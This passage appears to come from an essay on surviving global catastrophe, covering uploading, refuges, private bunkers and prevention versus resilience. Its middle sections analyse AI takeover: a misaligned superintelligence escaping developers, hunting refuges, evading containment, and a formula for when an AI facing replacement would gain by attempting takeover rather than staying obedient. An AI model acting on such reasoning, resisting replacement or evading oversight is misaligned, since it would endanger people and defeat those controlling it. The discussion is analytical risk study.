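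*The Singularity* (2010), by David Chalmers, gives one argument that uploading a mind kills the person and one that the person survives. The first is that if a scan leaves the original person alive, the copy seems to be someone else, and killing the original would hardly change that, so destructive scanning looks like death. The second imagines surgeons replacing 1% of a brain each month with electronic parts that work the same way. It is hard to say in which month the person would die, and if slow replacement preserves the person, it is unclear why fast replacement would not. Chalmers finds neither argument decisive and considers gradual replacement the safest route.

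Critics reject the premise that reproducing a brain's organization is enough to preserve a person. Massimo Pigliucci argues that consciousness may depend on biology, and that a simulated brain may not think, just as simulated photosynthesis doesn't make sugar. Eric Olson holds that each of us is a living animal, so copying a person's information leaves the person where they were. Nicholas Agar treats uploading as a bet in which a healthy person risks death for benefits that medicine might provide anyway. His argument is weaker for someone about to die in a catastrophe, who has little to lose.

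A mind that is already digital has no animal body to leave behind, so restoring it raises fewer doubts. On Parfit's view, someone restored from last night's backup has in effect forgotten a day. But if survival requires a process that never stops, every restart creates a new person. If a false alarm led the operator to start a backup while the original was still running elsewhere, two people would have an equal claim to the same job, savings and family, so they should agree beforehand who would keep what.

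These disputes matter less for the recovery of civilization. A copied surgeon could operate and train students whether or not she was the same person who had learned the skill. Whether emulated people are conscious matters more, because if they feel nothing, a world in which only they survived would have working cities but nobody whose life could go well. It would also count as human extinction. Until there is better evidence about consciousness, the safer use of digital minds is to help living survivors, for example by running power stations during a pandemic or teaching children skills their parents had lost.

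## Why hiding offers little protection from a hostile superintelligence

Shelters, vaults and backups work best against dangers that do not react to them. A misaligned superintelligence that wanted nobody to survive could search for survivors and adapt to their plans, which makes it an agency risk. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also use the term for an actor that tries to reach everybody for some other purpose and kills them by accident, so a superintelligence could pose this risk without wanting people dead.

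Beckstead calls runaway AI an overkill scenario because he expects it would easily destroy any survivors. Whether he is right depends largely on how long a refuge could stay hidden.

### How a search would find a refuge

A refuge leaves traces before anyone moves in. Its builders have to buy digging equipment, air filters, generators and hundreds of tonnes of food, and these purchases appear in invoices, customs forms and bank records. Drivers and engineers remember the site, and satellites photograph it during construction. If the crew changed every year, as Jebari proposed, former occupants would know the site too. Paying in cash and keeping records on paper would leave less to find, but the satellite images and the builders' memories would remain.

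An occupied refuge also gives off heat. If the 1.5 megawatts needed to grow food for 150 people came up through one square kilometre of ground, the heat would be about twenty times the natural flow from the Earth's interior. Building deep would hide the heat for a time, because it takes decades to pass through 100 metres of solid rock. A crew living on stored food would also produce much less of it. But even a deep refuge with large stores would need a door, and probably an aerial so that the occupants could learn what is happening outside.

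Once the occupants have sealed themselves in, they can do little about a search. If the AI starts looking nearby, they cannot move elsewhere with ten years of food, and any delivery could reveal where they are. Submarines can move but have to surface within months, and a settlement on Mars would be easy to find. Uncontacted peoples need no deliveries, but outsiders know roughly where many of them live.

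The AI could also take its time. Suppose it has a 10% chance each year of finding any given refuge. If there are ten refuges and it finds them independently, there is nearly a 99% chance that at least one is still hidden after ten years, but only a 5% chance after fifty. The real odds would probably be worse, because equipment, papers and people in the first refuge it opened could lead it to the others. It might not even have to search, because a sealed refuge seems able to last about ten years at most, and then the occupants would have to come out.

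### Extinction as a side effect

A superintelligence might also end human life without looking for anyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the best-known case for this in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that people who build a superhuman AI will lose control of it by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). Part of their reasoning, according to Lawfare, is that training an AI to succeed also trains it to want things, and its developers will struggle to choose what it wants. Evolution similarly favoured people who survived and had children, yet left them with a craving for ice cream.

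The book illustrates the danger with a story about an AI called Sable, which escapes from its developers, gets people to work for it and builds its own industry. In The Spectator's summary, solar cells darken the sky until crops fail, small fusion generators copy themselves every hour, and the planet heats up until only machines can stand it. The *Book review* on the blog I'd Rather Be Writing notes that people die because the industry keeps growing, not because of a coordinated strike. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* points out that Yudkowsky and Soares offer the story only as an example of what could happen.

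*Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* argues that a superintelligence would keep pushing the world towards whatever state it preferred, and that most possible states have no people in them. The conditions people need are also unlikely to be the most useful for its projects. It might cover the land with factories and scorch it with their waste heat, capture all the sun's energy, or cool the planet close to absolute zero for efficient computing. Some people reply that the sun offers far more energy than life on Earth does, so the AI could leave the Earth alone. *But why would the AI kill us?* answers that an indifferent AI could take both, as long as harvesting living things yielded more energy than it used.

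A rough calculation indicates how much industry it would take to overheat the planet. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre on average and has to radiate the same amount back into space. The heat it radiates rises roughly with the fourth power of its temperature in kelvins. To warm the surface by 30°C, from 288 to 318 kelvins, industry would have to increase that heat by

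(318/288)⁴ − 1 ≈ 49%

This comes to about 60,000 trillion watts, or 3,000 times as much power as people use now. Energy use growing by 2% a year would reach that level in about four centuries. An industry that doubled every year would get there in less than twelve years. The calculation leaves out feedbacks such as extra water vapour, which would make the warming faster.

People deep underground would outlive those on the surface because rock warms slowly. Refuges help against an asteroid winter because the dust eventually settles, but if industry kept heating the Earth, there might never be a safe time to come out.

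### The RAND report

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined how an AI could kill everyone, not just cause a collapse that left survivors. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon tried to refute their starting hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they asked whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try.

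Vermeer and colleagues studied three methods an AI might use to cause human extinction, starting with nuclear war, and found no plausible way for it to succeed with nuclear weapons. The nine nuclear states have more than 12,000 warheads, but people are too numerous and too widely scattered for these to hit everyone. Even if strikes set fire to the places with the most fuel, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not cover all usable farmland.

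Pathogens worried Vermeer and his colleagues more. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But they judged that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone it reached. The AI would then have to deal with the communities that had isolated themselves. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes their conclusion that they could not tell whether this was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out.

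The third method was to heat the climate deliberately, using industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic that people produce each year, could leave nowhere on Earth habitable, whereas people could escape warming from carbon dioxide by moving towards the poles. The report calls this method a true extinction threat, though it found AI's role unclear.

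In the pandemic scenario, isolated people are the last obstacle to extinction, so each additional refuge gives the AI more work. But if the climate stayed too hot for centuries, refuges with ten years of food would only delay extinction. According to the report, an attacker could also combine methods, for example by firing nuclear weapons at any large groups that had survived a pandemic.

In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory (2025) objected that a superintelligence would not have to choose from three methods people had already thought of. It could also take power while killing far fewer people than extinction would require. In 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after German bombing killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about one in 8,000 of the country's population. Once in control, an AI could end human life by any means and at any speed.

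The Dutch example is an imperfect comparison, because the German army had already invaded. Allied armies that remained undefeated elsewhere also later liberated the Netherlands. No such allies would exist after a worldwide takeover, which strengthens the Observatory's argument. One commenter on its article replied that RAND had deliberately limited its study to methods of extinction, and that critics should describe a method it had missed.

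### Which capabilities each side assumes

Vermeer and colleagues concluded that an AI could exterminate people only if it met four requirements. The table compares their assumptions with the story Yudkowsky and Soares tell.

| Requirement | RAND report | Yudkowsky and Soares's story |
|---|---|---|
| An aim of causing extinction | Necessary, because none of the three methods could cause it by accident | Unnecessary, because people die as a side effect |
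| Control of physical systems | Weapons, laboratories and factories of known kinds | New machines that the AI designs for itself |
| Ability to persuade people and avoid detection | Necessary until the plan succeeds | Most important early on, before the AI has its own industry |
| Ability to operate without human workers | Not possible with present infrastructure | Possible with machines that copy themselves |

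The ability to operate without human workers matters most. An AI that depends on people to run power stations and replace broken chips would destroy itself by killing them, unless it had robots that could do this work. Vermeer accepts that somebody could build an AI that met all four requirements, perhaps unintentionally, so the RAND report does not refute Yudkowsky and Soares. Its evidence concerns what known weapons would do to a scattered human population, not industrial growth that continues until the Earth is uninhabitable.

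Yudkowsky and Soares's story is not evidence that generators could be built to copy themselves every hour. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against treating an AI's exceptional performance on a cognitive task as proof of a complete path to extinction, because every step on the path needs its own argument. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

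### Weaker AIs and unfinished takeovers

Refuges would be more useful against an AI that was dangerous but could not maintain the machines it ran on. It might start a pandemic and then lose electricity as the people who ran the grid died or stayed at home. The occupants of a refuge would only have to hide until those machines failed, and a few years of food might be enough.

People might also stop a takeover partway through. Gruetzemacher lists five things an advanced AI needs to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, electricity, factories and robots. Authorities could contain it by cutting off enough of these. Hidden copies could start again when services returned, so the shutdown might have to last months or years.

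During that time a refuge could keep clean copies of software from before the incident. It could also shelter engineers who had never dealt with the AI, which would be useful if the AI tried to talk people into releasing it.

An AI might also spare people, perhaps because it cared about them slightly or still needed their work. Refuges would then add almost nothing, since people outside would survive too. A secret refuge could even be dangerous. *But why would the AI kill us?* notes that, besides wanting resources, an AI might attack people because those who have built one superintelligence could build another. An AI that spared most people might therefore still attack a hidden bunker full of engineers and computers.

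In a war between AIs, each side would mainly attack the other's machines. People would die because they lived near the targets or relied on the same power lines. A remote refuge with no powerful computers could survive the fighting, much as it might survive a war between countries. Its occupants could then come out and rebuild if the winning AI cared about people. Otherwise, they would still be at risk from a search or from the winner's expanding industry.

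Gruetzemacher discusses a smaller conflict of this kind, which Vermeer proposed, in which people release an AI designed to hunt down a rogue one. The hunter would probably need as much freedom as its target to be effective, so people could end up with two AIs they could not control.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 AI takeovers would end in extinction if there were no refuges. In 90 of them, the AI meets all four of RAND's requirements, and refuges save humanity in only 1% of these cases. In the other 10, the AI breaks down or loses a war, and refuges save humanity in half. Refuges would then prevent about six extinctions, five of them in cases where the AI failed. This example suggests that refuge builders should prepare for an AI that might fail. Several years of supplies, along with equipment that works without a network, would probably do more good than elaborate concealment.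 The same applies to bunkers that technology founders build for themselves.

### Hard physical limits and deterrence

Gruetzemacher disputes the view that people could never regain control from a superintelligence. He wants to use physical and mathematical limits to make recovery possible where it otherwise wouldn't be, though with very heavy losses. People would not have to outthink the AI, because no amount of intelligence would let it use a network to operate a switch that isn't connected to one, or guess a sufficiently long random key. It would have to rely on less certain methods, such as persuading the person who held the key, and these might fail or reveal what it was doing.

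Experts building such defences would first have to list every condition that containment depends on, and an AI would need to find only one that they had missed. Gruetzemacher expects compiling the list to take great resources and is unsure which organisation could manage it. His examples also assume that systems now considered secure would withstand a superintelligence.

People would remain a weak point. Even if two operators had to approve a restart, the same false report could deceive both. The limits would also have to apply in most countries, or the AI could operate from a country without them. Gruetzemacher considers resilience politically easier than slowing AI development. That is plausible for food stocks, but much less so for worldwide rules on robots and power stations.

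Whether strong defences would deter a takeover, as Gruetzemacher hopes, depends partly on what the AI has to lose. Suppose it values a successful takeover at 1, a failed one at 0, and continued obedience at u. If its chance of success is w, it gains by trying when

w > u

If an AI values obedience (u) at 0.3, cutting its chance of success (w) from 50% to 20% would deter it. But an AI that expected its developer to replace it next month might value obedience at only 0.01. Even a 2% chance of success would then be worth taking. Gruetzemacher notes that systems which know they will soon be replaced may take significant risks. Developers could also try to raise u. A promise to keep retired models, like Anthropic's, might do this if the AI believed it.

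Deterrence could also lead an AI to behave well until it was stronger. The delay would give people a chance to discover its aims, but they might hand it more power if they took its good behaviour as proof of safety.

### Losing control without losing lives

People can also lose control without any attack. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen as society needs human participation less. Companies now need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people repeat them, but AI could take over all these roles.

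Changes in one area can speed up changes in another. A company that leaves its decisions to AI may outcompete one that does not, then use its profits to lobby for rules that favour AI. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, as in some countries that depend on oil revenue. News and entertainment made by AI could persuade people that the change is natural. All this could happen even if every system did exactly what its owner asked, so making each AI obedient would not be enough to stop it.

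Gruetzemacher calls this "slow capture" and classes it as an accidental loss of control. He recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents. These suit sudden failures, such as a crash caused by trading programs, but are poorly suited to slow capture because dependence can grow for years without crossing an obvious limit.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that people could keep some autonomy in a world shaped by superintelligence, just as they make their own decisions within the laws of physics. But a superintelligence, unlike the laws of physics, could withdraw that autonomy whenever it chose. One of Kulveit's co-authors is more pessimistic, writing in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* that humanity could lose all its power and go extinct, suddenly or gradually, and that this may be more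 likely than not.

If people do survive, a shelter would have nothing to protect them from, since the air outside would be clean and the shops might be full. A community that refused to use AI could keep running its own affairs, much as the Amish decide for themselves which technologies to accept, but only if the surrounding state respected its land and its choices. That state would depend less and less on human support.

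Preparations in ordinary institutions would be more useful. A hospital, court or tax office could run without its AI systems for one week a year, with extra staff on hand to keep the public safe. If the regular staff could not do the work, managers would find out while people who could retrain the staff were still available.

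## Private bunkers and the ethics of unequal survival

Jebari, Turchin and Green proposed refuges that would serve humanity as a whole, whereas a private bunker serves whoever can pay for it. Some of the people most often linked to private bunkers lead the companies that develop advanced AI. Reports about these bunkers draw on planning documents, interviews and rumour, which are not equally reliable.

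### What technology leaders have built and said

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has the best-documented shelter. The journalist Guthrie Scrimgeour obtained plans of Zuckerberg's estate on the Hawaiian island of Kauai from the local planning department and described them in *Wired* in December 2023. *Mark Zuckerberg insists the 5,000-square-foot underground structure in his secret Hawaii compound* (Smith, 2024) repeats the main findings. The underground space covers more than 5,000 square feet (465 square metres) and has its own energy and food supplies, an escape hatch, and what looks like a blast-resistant door of metal and concrete. Zuckerberg told Bloomberg that it was "just like a little shelter" and "like a basement".

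That description has some basis. Scrimgeour called it a storm shelter when he spoke to Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2025), and a hurricane damaged thousands of homes on Kauai in 1992. But nearly all the workers had to sign nondisclosure agreements, and he told Duran, in *Why Are Silicon Valley’s Utopians Prepping for Collapse?*, that the shelter and the secrecy together suggested preparation for doomsday. Duran's figure of more than 100 people is the capacity of the whole estate, including guest houses. If they all went underground, each would have about 50 square feet, the size of a small bathroom. Scrimgeour estimated that Zuckerberg had spent over $300 million on the estate, and Fortune (2026) puts his land on the island at more than 2,300 acres.

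Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal, became a New Zealand citizen in 2011. RTÉ describes his plan for a complex of about 18 acres on the South Island, with buildings set into the hills for himself, his guests and staff. The local council refused permission in 2022 because of the effect on the landscape, according to Exame (2026). Energy Skeptic's *Billionaire apocalypse bunkers & other hideouts* states that Thiel already has a bunker in New Zealand, but the complex that best fits this description never got permission.

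Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that he had guns, gold, antibiotics, water, gas masks and land in Big Sur, California, that he could fly to. Harrison Dupré (2025), in *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society*, presents these as preparations for a disaster caused by AI. But Altman also mentioned an engineered virus and nuclear war in the interview, and gas masks and antibiotics would be more useful against those than against AI. Exame reports that he now talks about reinforced concrete basements and says armed conflict is a recent reason he takes the matter more seriously.

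Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, reportedly told his team in 2023 that they would "definitely" build a bunker before releasing AGI, an AI with general abilities at or above the human level. Fortune (2025) takes the remark from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, which relies on people who were present. Sutskever expected governments to want the technology so badly that its makers would need protection from people fighting over it, rather than from the AI itself. He said that entering the bunker would be optional. There is no public evidence that anyone began building it.

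LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman guessed that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires had some "apocalypse insurance", but he was giving an impression of his peers and cited no survey. *THE BUNKER CLASS* (Stacy, 2026) quotes him comparing this insurance to buying a vacation home, so an ordinary house in New Zealand would count. Duran writes instead that about half have invested in some kind of bunker kit, which makes the guess sound like a count of bunkers.

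*Der Spiegel* put technology billionaires on its cover on 27 November 2026 and called them dictators of AI, according to Glavcom's *Технологічні мільярдери створюють новий світовий порядок*. Ziua News' *Der Spiegel* (2026) summarizes the magazine's complaint that the billionaires promise to end poverty and disease while warning that AI could destroy the world. It lists mostly old evidence of their preparations, namely Zuckerberg's shelter and Altman's remarks from 2016. Omni's *AI-miljardärer tycks vänta på jordens undergång* adds the investor Marc Andreessen's planned city in California, which, at 400,000 people, is too large to be a plausible hiding place.

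A project in Argentina looks more like a refuge. Kommersant's *Бункерный синдром охватил богачей* cites a Financial Times report on a 32,000-hectare site in the foothills of the Andes that already has houses and an airstrip. The project's members have discussed installing computers that could keep running AI if the internet went down.

### What companies sell

Exame lists several commercial shelters, with the sellers' prices and capacities. The Czech company Oppidum offers a basic model from €7.5 million and a top version at $40 million, with its own power supply and a vault for works of art. Vivos, an American company, runs xPoint, a South Dakota site with 575 bunkers of about 204 square metres, each for 10 to 24 people. Another American company, SAFE, has announced Aerie, a $300 million underground club for 625 members.

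If the stated figures are accurate, xPoint could hold between 5,750 and 13,800 people, and Aerie would cost $480,000 per member. Neither figure measures how long the occupants could survive. Manufacturers report that demand has risen by up to 1,000% during conflicts, but without a starting number, this could mean an increase from two orders to 22.

### What can go wrong

A bunker protects its owner only if the owner can reach it in time. A flight from California to New Zealand takes about 12 hours, while a nuclear missile can cross an ocean in half an hour. The pilot may want to stay with his family or bring them along. A pandemic gives more time, but an owner who waits for clear evidence may find the airports closed or arrive already infected.

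Once inside a bunker, the owner depends on the guards. The writer Douglas Rushkoff recounts in *Survival of the Richest* (2022) how five wealthy men invited him to a desert resort and asked how they could control their guards once money was worthless. They considered locking up the food with a combination only they knew, making guards wear disciplinary collars, and replacing them with robots. Rushkoff advised them to treat their guards well now. Guards could torture the owner for a secret combination, and robots would need technicians, who might also rebel.

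Letting guards bring their families would give them a better reason to be loyal, but the food would run out much sooner. Suppose a bunker has five years of food for eight people. If ten guards each bring three relatives, the food will last the 48 people ten months. To feed everyone for five years, the owner would need six times the stores, along with much more space, air and water.

Equipment also fails while nobody is using it. Fuel goes stale, seals harden and batteries die, so somebody has to keep replacing them for decades before any disaster. Residents can also find it difficult to live together, even in peacetime. Energy Skeptic cites a 2024 news story about lawsuits, complaints and violence at a South Dakota bunker community, evidently xPoint.

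A bunker owner has to escape all of these weaknesses, so the probabilities multiply, as they do for the layers of defence. As an invented example, suppose an owner has a 70% chance of arriving in time, the equipment then has an 80% chance of working, the guards have an 80% chance of staying loyal, and the stores have a 70% chance of lasting long enough. The chance that everything goes right is about 31%. A stronger door may add little, because the other protections can still fail.

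A buyer can test a bunker's filters and run its generator for a month, but cannot test how it would perform after the outside world collapsed. The seller of a bad bunker may therefore never face a complaint, because customers who discovered the worst faults would have no working courts. Competition will then tend to improve visible features, such as the pool and the art gallery, more than the systems that keep people alive. Sealing the family and staff inside for several months would be a much better test than inspecting the rooms.

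### Whether people may buy their own safety

People may buy fire extinguishers, health insurance and houses on high ground even though others cannot afford them, and a private bunker seems no different. Stocking it with food years before a disaster need not deprive anyone, because farmers can grow more, but buying food during the panic would. A ban on bunkers would save nobody outside them, and owners could spend the money on luxuries instead.

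A large private refuge can harm its neighbours long before any disaster. Scrimgeour told Duran that in 2016 Zuckerberg filed lawsuits that would have forced Native Hawaiians with inherited rights to plots inside his estate to sell them or bid against him at auction. Zuckerberg withdrew after an outcry, but the cases continued under one co-owner, whom he publicly supported. This is a good reason to protect land rights on Kauai, but it is not an objection to people storing food in a cellar.

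A more serious objection applies to people who profit from creating a danger. Rushkoff describes a "Mindset" in which billionaires try to earn enough to escape the problems they cause. People can accept that someone owns a private refuge, but they will worry if the owner also decides how much risk everyone else faces.

The worry is partly about incentives. Let B be an executive's personal gain from a risky project, p the chance that it causes a catastrophe, L the executive's own loss in that catastrophe, and s the share of the loss that a bunker would prevent. A selfish executive goes ahead if

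B > p · (1 − s) · L

If L is 50 times B, the executive accepts a risk of up to 2% without a bunker. A bunker that prevents half the loss raises the limit to 4%, while one that prevents a tenth raises it only to 2.2%. Most private bunkers are probably closer to the second case, because their owners would still lose their friends, companies and ordinary lives.

Removing the bunkers would also leave the larger problem unsolved. The inequality leaves out everyone else's losses, so even an executive without a bunker would accept far more risk than the public should. Liability rules and outside control over dangerous projects address this directly. The objection is strongest as a demand for fairness. Those who gain from a danger owe protection to the people they expose to it, and a private shelter does not provide that protection.

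### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between leaving an institution that is getting worse (exit) and complaining or working to improve it (voice). Exit can weaken voice if the people who leave are those who would have complained most effectively. Hirschman observed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though customers could switch to trucks. The most demanding customers switched, so the railways lost the people most likely to force an improvement.

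Private bunkers could weaken efforts to prevent catastrophe. Billionaires have unusual access to politicians and could press for safer laboratories or stricter rules on AI, but they may press less hard if their bunkers make them feel safe. Poorer people, who would remain exposed, have less influence.

But a bunker is a very incomplete exit, because its owner keeps living in the same society until disaster strikes. People who fear a catastrophe may also use exit and voice together, as Musk did by investing in DeepMind while planning for Mars. Exame reports that in September 2026 Altman and Musk publicly supported a call by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for AI companies to slow development of their most advanced models. Hirschman later concluded that exit had strengthened voice in East Germany in 1989, when the flight of thousands of citizens encouraged others to protest.

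Buying a bunker could plausibly make people do less for prevention, but no one has measured whether it does. Simply comparing owners with other rich people would be misleading, because owners probably worried more about catastrophe before they bought. It would be more informative to follow the same people before and after they buy a bunker.

### Unequal survival or none

If a catastrophe killed everyone outside, a bunker would be valuable even if its places had been allocated unfairly, because its occupants could have descendants. Closing it for the sake of equality would harm its occupants and help nobody. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality.

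The argument is sound, but few private bunkers could provide the benefit. A family and its guards would number well below Rodriguez's range of 100 to 1,000 people for a lasting population, and many owners are past the age of having children. A full xPoint would be large enough if its occupants survived, but few catastrophes would leave humanity dependent on it. An owner who wants to justify a bunker by its value to humanity should therefore make room for many younger people and share its location with other refuges so that survivors could meet.

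### Turning neighbours away

In 1961, Americans argued over who should be allowed into a fallout shelter. During the Berlin crisis that July, President Kennedy called for more civil defence, and many families considered building shelters at home. In August, *Time* quoted a man near Chicago who planned to mount a machine gun at his shelter's hatch to keep the neighbours out.

The Jesuit priest L. C. McHugh defended such owners in the magazine *America* that September. He argued that a family could treat people trying to break into its shelter as unjust attackers and repel them by force. He also advised readers to think twice before giving their family's places to friends or strangers. Angus Dun, the Episcopal bishop of Washington, called that attitude immoral. He thought the people most needed after an attack would be the least likely to dig a private hole with no room for neighbours.

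McHugh's case is strongest if the shelter is full, one more person would doom everyone, and the neighbours could have built their own. But many people could not build one because they rented flats or lacked the money. The government soon put more emphasis on community shelters in existing buildings. Space in these was still limited, but fewer families had to defend their own shelters. Public shelters on the Swiss scale would leave no one out, because they have a place for everyone.

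The biologist Garrett Hardin made a similar argument about countries in *Lifeboat Ethics* (1974). He imagined a boat with 50 people aboard and room for ten more, while 100 others swim nearby. Taking everyone would sink the boat, and taking ten would use up its safety margin and require a way to choose them. Hardin preferred to take nobody. He used the image to oppose food aid to poor countries and immigration from them.

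Critics replied that rich countries are not full boats and that they trade with the people in the water. The philosopher Onora O'Neill added in *Lifeboat Earth* (1975) that people in a well-supplied boat who deny others food or water are killing them without justification. Hardin's image fits a sealed refuge better than a country, because a refuge's air equipment can support only so many people. Food is more flexible, since a refuge with ten years of food for 100 people could admit ten more and still have about nine years' supply, a reduction that may be worth accepting to save ten lives. Builders also choose the number of places beforehand, so they cannot treat a shortage as simple bad luck.

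### Choosing who gets a place

Selling places is the easiest way to fill a refuge, and it raises the money to build one. But it selects people for wealth, which is a poor guide to whether they have practical skills such as delivering a baby or repairing a pump. A fairer scheme would make each buyer pay for a second place and give that place away by lottery.

A lottery gives everyone the same chance and, if officials draw the names in public, is hard to corrupt. But it may not select people with necessary skills. If one adult in 250 is a doctor, a random group of 150 has a 55% chance of containing none. Jebari's permanent staff would solve this problem for his refuge. A parent who wins a place may also refuse to enter without their children.

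Choosing a refuge's occupants by skill improves the group's prospects, but somebody has to decide which skills count. A committee of today's professionals might overvalue occupations like their own and forget farmers and midwives. Age limits would help a small group to have children, and they treat people more equally than limits by race or sex would, because everyone is young at some point. Age limits would still exclude older people with rare experience, so a refuge would need exceptions.

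Bunker places for political leaders can preserve lawful authority and control of the armed forces. They also protect the people who decide whether to risk a war, which raises the same objection as the captain's private lifeboat. Not every official will accept a place. Chief Justice Earl Warren reportedly returned his pass to an American government bunker because it had no place for his wife.

In 1842, an American court considered using both skill and chance to choose who stays in an overloaded boat. After the *William Brown* hit an iceberg and sank, sailors had thrown passengers out of such a boat. The judge told the jury that the sailors who were needed to handle the boat could stay, but that everyone else should have drawn lots. The jury convicted one sailor, Alexander Holmes, of manslaughter.

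A refuge could use the same principle. If it had 150 places, the organizers might fill 30 by drawing lots among people with the necessary skills and the other 120 by drawing lots among younger adults. Those adults could bring their children, who would count toward the 120. The organizers could keep the site secret, but they should publish the rule before they build, while people who think it unfair still have time to change it.

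## When prevention must come first

Money spent on refuges, food stores or vaults could have gone to preventing catastrophes. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, however, thought that modern societies usually spent too much on prevention. His *Searching for Safety* (1988) contrasts two strategies, anticipation and resilience. Anticipation means predicting a danger and stopping it before it does damage, which Wildavsky called "a mode of control by a central mind" (quoted in *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on the book). Resilience means learning from errors and recovering in better shape. Anticipation suits known, predictable dangers, such as cholera in drinking water, while resilience suits unknown ones, because people can't prevent a danger they haven't thought of.

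Wildavsky (1979), in *Trial Without Error*, a letter about the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, had already given his main reasons for favoring resilience over prevention. Possible dangers vastly outnumber those that have occurred, and a society that guards against them all uses up resources it would need after a surprise. It also hands the work to large organizations, whose uniform response may be wrong everywhere at once. He would guard only against the most likely or worst dangers and keep several sources of energy, so that a country could cope if one failed. He accepted that every society needs some of both strategies and should sometimes prevent large-scale harm.

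### When the first failure is the last

Trial and error works only if someone survives to correct the error. Wildavsky wrote about generations of a technology that "the second generation can not learn from the first if there isn't one", and the same is true of generations of people.

Suppose a technology fails in one trial out of ten, and engineers can halve the failure rate after every failure. If each failure destroys only one plant, three failures bring the rate down to about 1%. But if a failure kills everyone, nobody is left to learn from it. The rate stays at 10% until then, and humanity has only a 12% chance of getting through 20 trials. If it did, people would have seen 20 successes in a row and might well think the technology was safe.

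Uncertainty can then be a reason to wait. Suppose a project would bring a benefit of 10 units but has a 5% chance of causing a permanent loss of 1,000 instead. Going ahead has an expected value of −40.5, and preparations that halved the loss would raise this only to −15.5. If a study costing 1 unit could reveal whether the project was safe, doing the study first would raise the expected value to 8.5. This assumes that researchers can find the danger without carrying out the project. Wildavsky doubted that they usually could, and quoted the economist Herbert Simon's view that analysis is often much less reliable than experience. Some dangers, such as reactor accidents, vary in size, and people can learn about the largest from the smaller ones.

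### Conditions that favour prevention

A simple calculation helps to compare the two strategies. Let P be the chance of a global catastrophe (c · g in the earlier formula) and e the chance that humanity never recovers from it. Let D be the loss from deaths and suffering during the catastrophe, and X the further loss if there is no recovery. The expected loss is

P · (D + e · X)

Prevention that cuts P by a share f removes that share of the whole loss. Resilience that cuts e by a share h affects only the part due to failed recovery. If that part is a share s of the whole, with s = e · X / (D + e · X), prevention does more good for the same money when

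f > h · s

If e is 10% and X is ten times D, s is 50%, so preventing a quarter of all catastrophes is worth as much as halving e. If someone gives later generations so much weight that X is a thousand times D, s rises to 99%, and preventing a given share of catastrophes is worth almost the same as cutting e by that share. Resilience is worth more if it also saves lives during the catastrophe, as emergency food would, because cutting D by a share k adds k · (1 − s) to the right-hand side.

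If survivors cannot recover no matter what anyone prepares, as with permanent disempowerment, h is zero and prevention is the only useful strategy. A threat that adapts to refuges can also bring h close to zero. If a refuge would save humanity half the time if it stayed hidden, but a hostile AI finds it nine times out of ten, the refuge saves humanity only 5% of the time.

Prevention also matters more when one cause can defeat every layer of defence. In the earlier example, c, g and e gave a 1% chance of extinction. If there is also a 3% chance that an AI disables every layer by seizing the systems that run laboratories, emergency services and food depots, the total is about 4%. Halving e lowers the total only to 3.5%, while halving the chance of the seizure lowers it to 2.5%.

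Finally, the deaths before recovery may be intolerable in themselves. A 10% chance per century of a catastrophe that kills half of the world's eight billion people means 400 million expected deaths per century, even if recovery is certain.

### A danger that returns every century

A good chance of recovery is less reassuring when the danger recurs. If there is a 10% chance of catastrophe per century and a 90% chance of recovering from each catastrophe, the chance of an unrecovered catastrophe is 1% per century. The chance of avoiding one for 20 centuries is 0.99^20, or about 82%.

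| Case | No unrecovered catastrophe in 20 centuries | No catastrophe at all |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of catastrophe, 90% recovery | 82% | 12% |
| 10% chance of catastrophe, 95% recovery | 90% | 12% |
| 5% chance of catastrophe, 90% recovery | 90% | 36% |

By the halving rule, both improvements help long-term survival equally. But with better recovery alone, people would still go through two catastrophes on average, compared with one if prevention improved.

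The calculation assumes that people recover within the century and are as well prepared the next time. They may be less prepared, because each catastrophe uses up stockpiles and easily accessible fuel. If the chance of recovery fell to 70% after the first catastrophe, the chance of lasting 20 centuries would drop from 82% to 66%.

Any fixed risk of an unrecovered catastrophe also adds up to a large one over enough time. At 1% per century, a society has a 37% chance of avoiding such a catastrophe for 100 centuries. If it instead halved the risk every century, starting from 1%, it would have a 98% chance of never suffering one. A society that relies on resilience therefore needs to use the time it gains to make catastrophes rarer or recovery more certain.

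### Conditions that favour resilience

Resilience has the advantage when nobody knows where the danger will come from. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call a danger unseen if a small group creates it unknowingly, and latent if a large part of society does. Asbestos was a latent danger, though never a threat to the species. If unknown causes account for 30% of P, perfect prevention of every known cause would still leave that 30%. A food reserve could help no matter what ruined the harvest.

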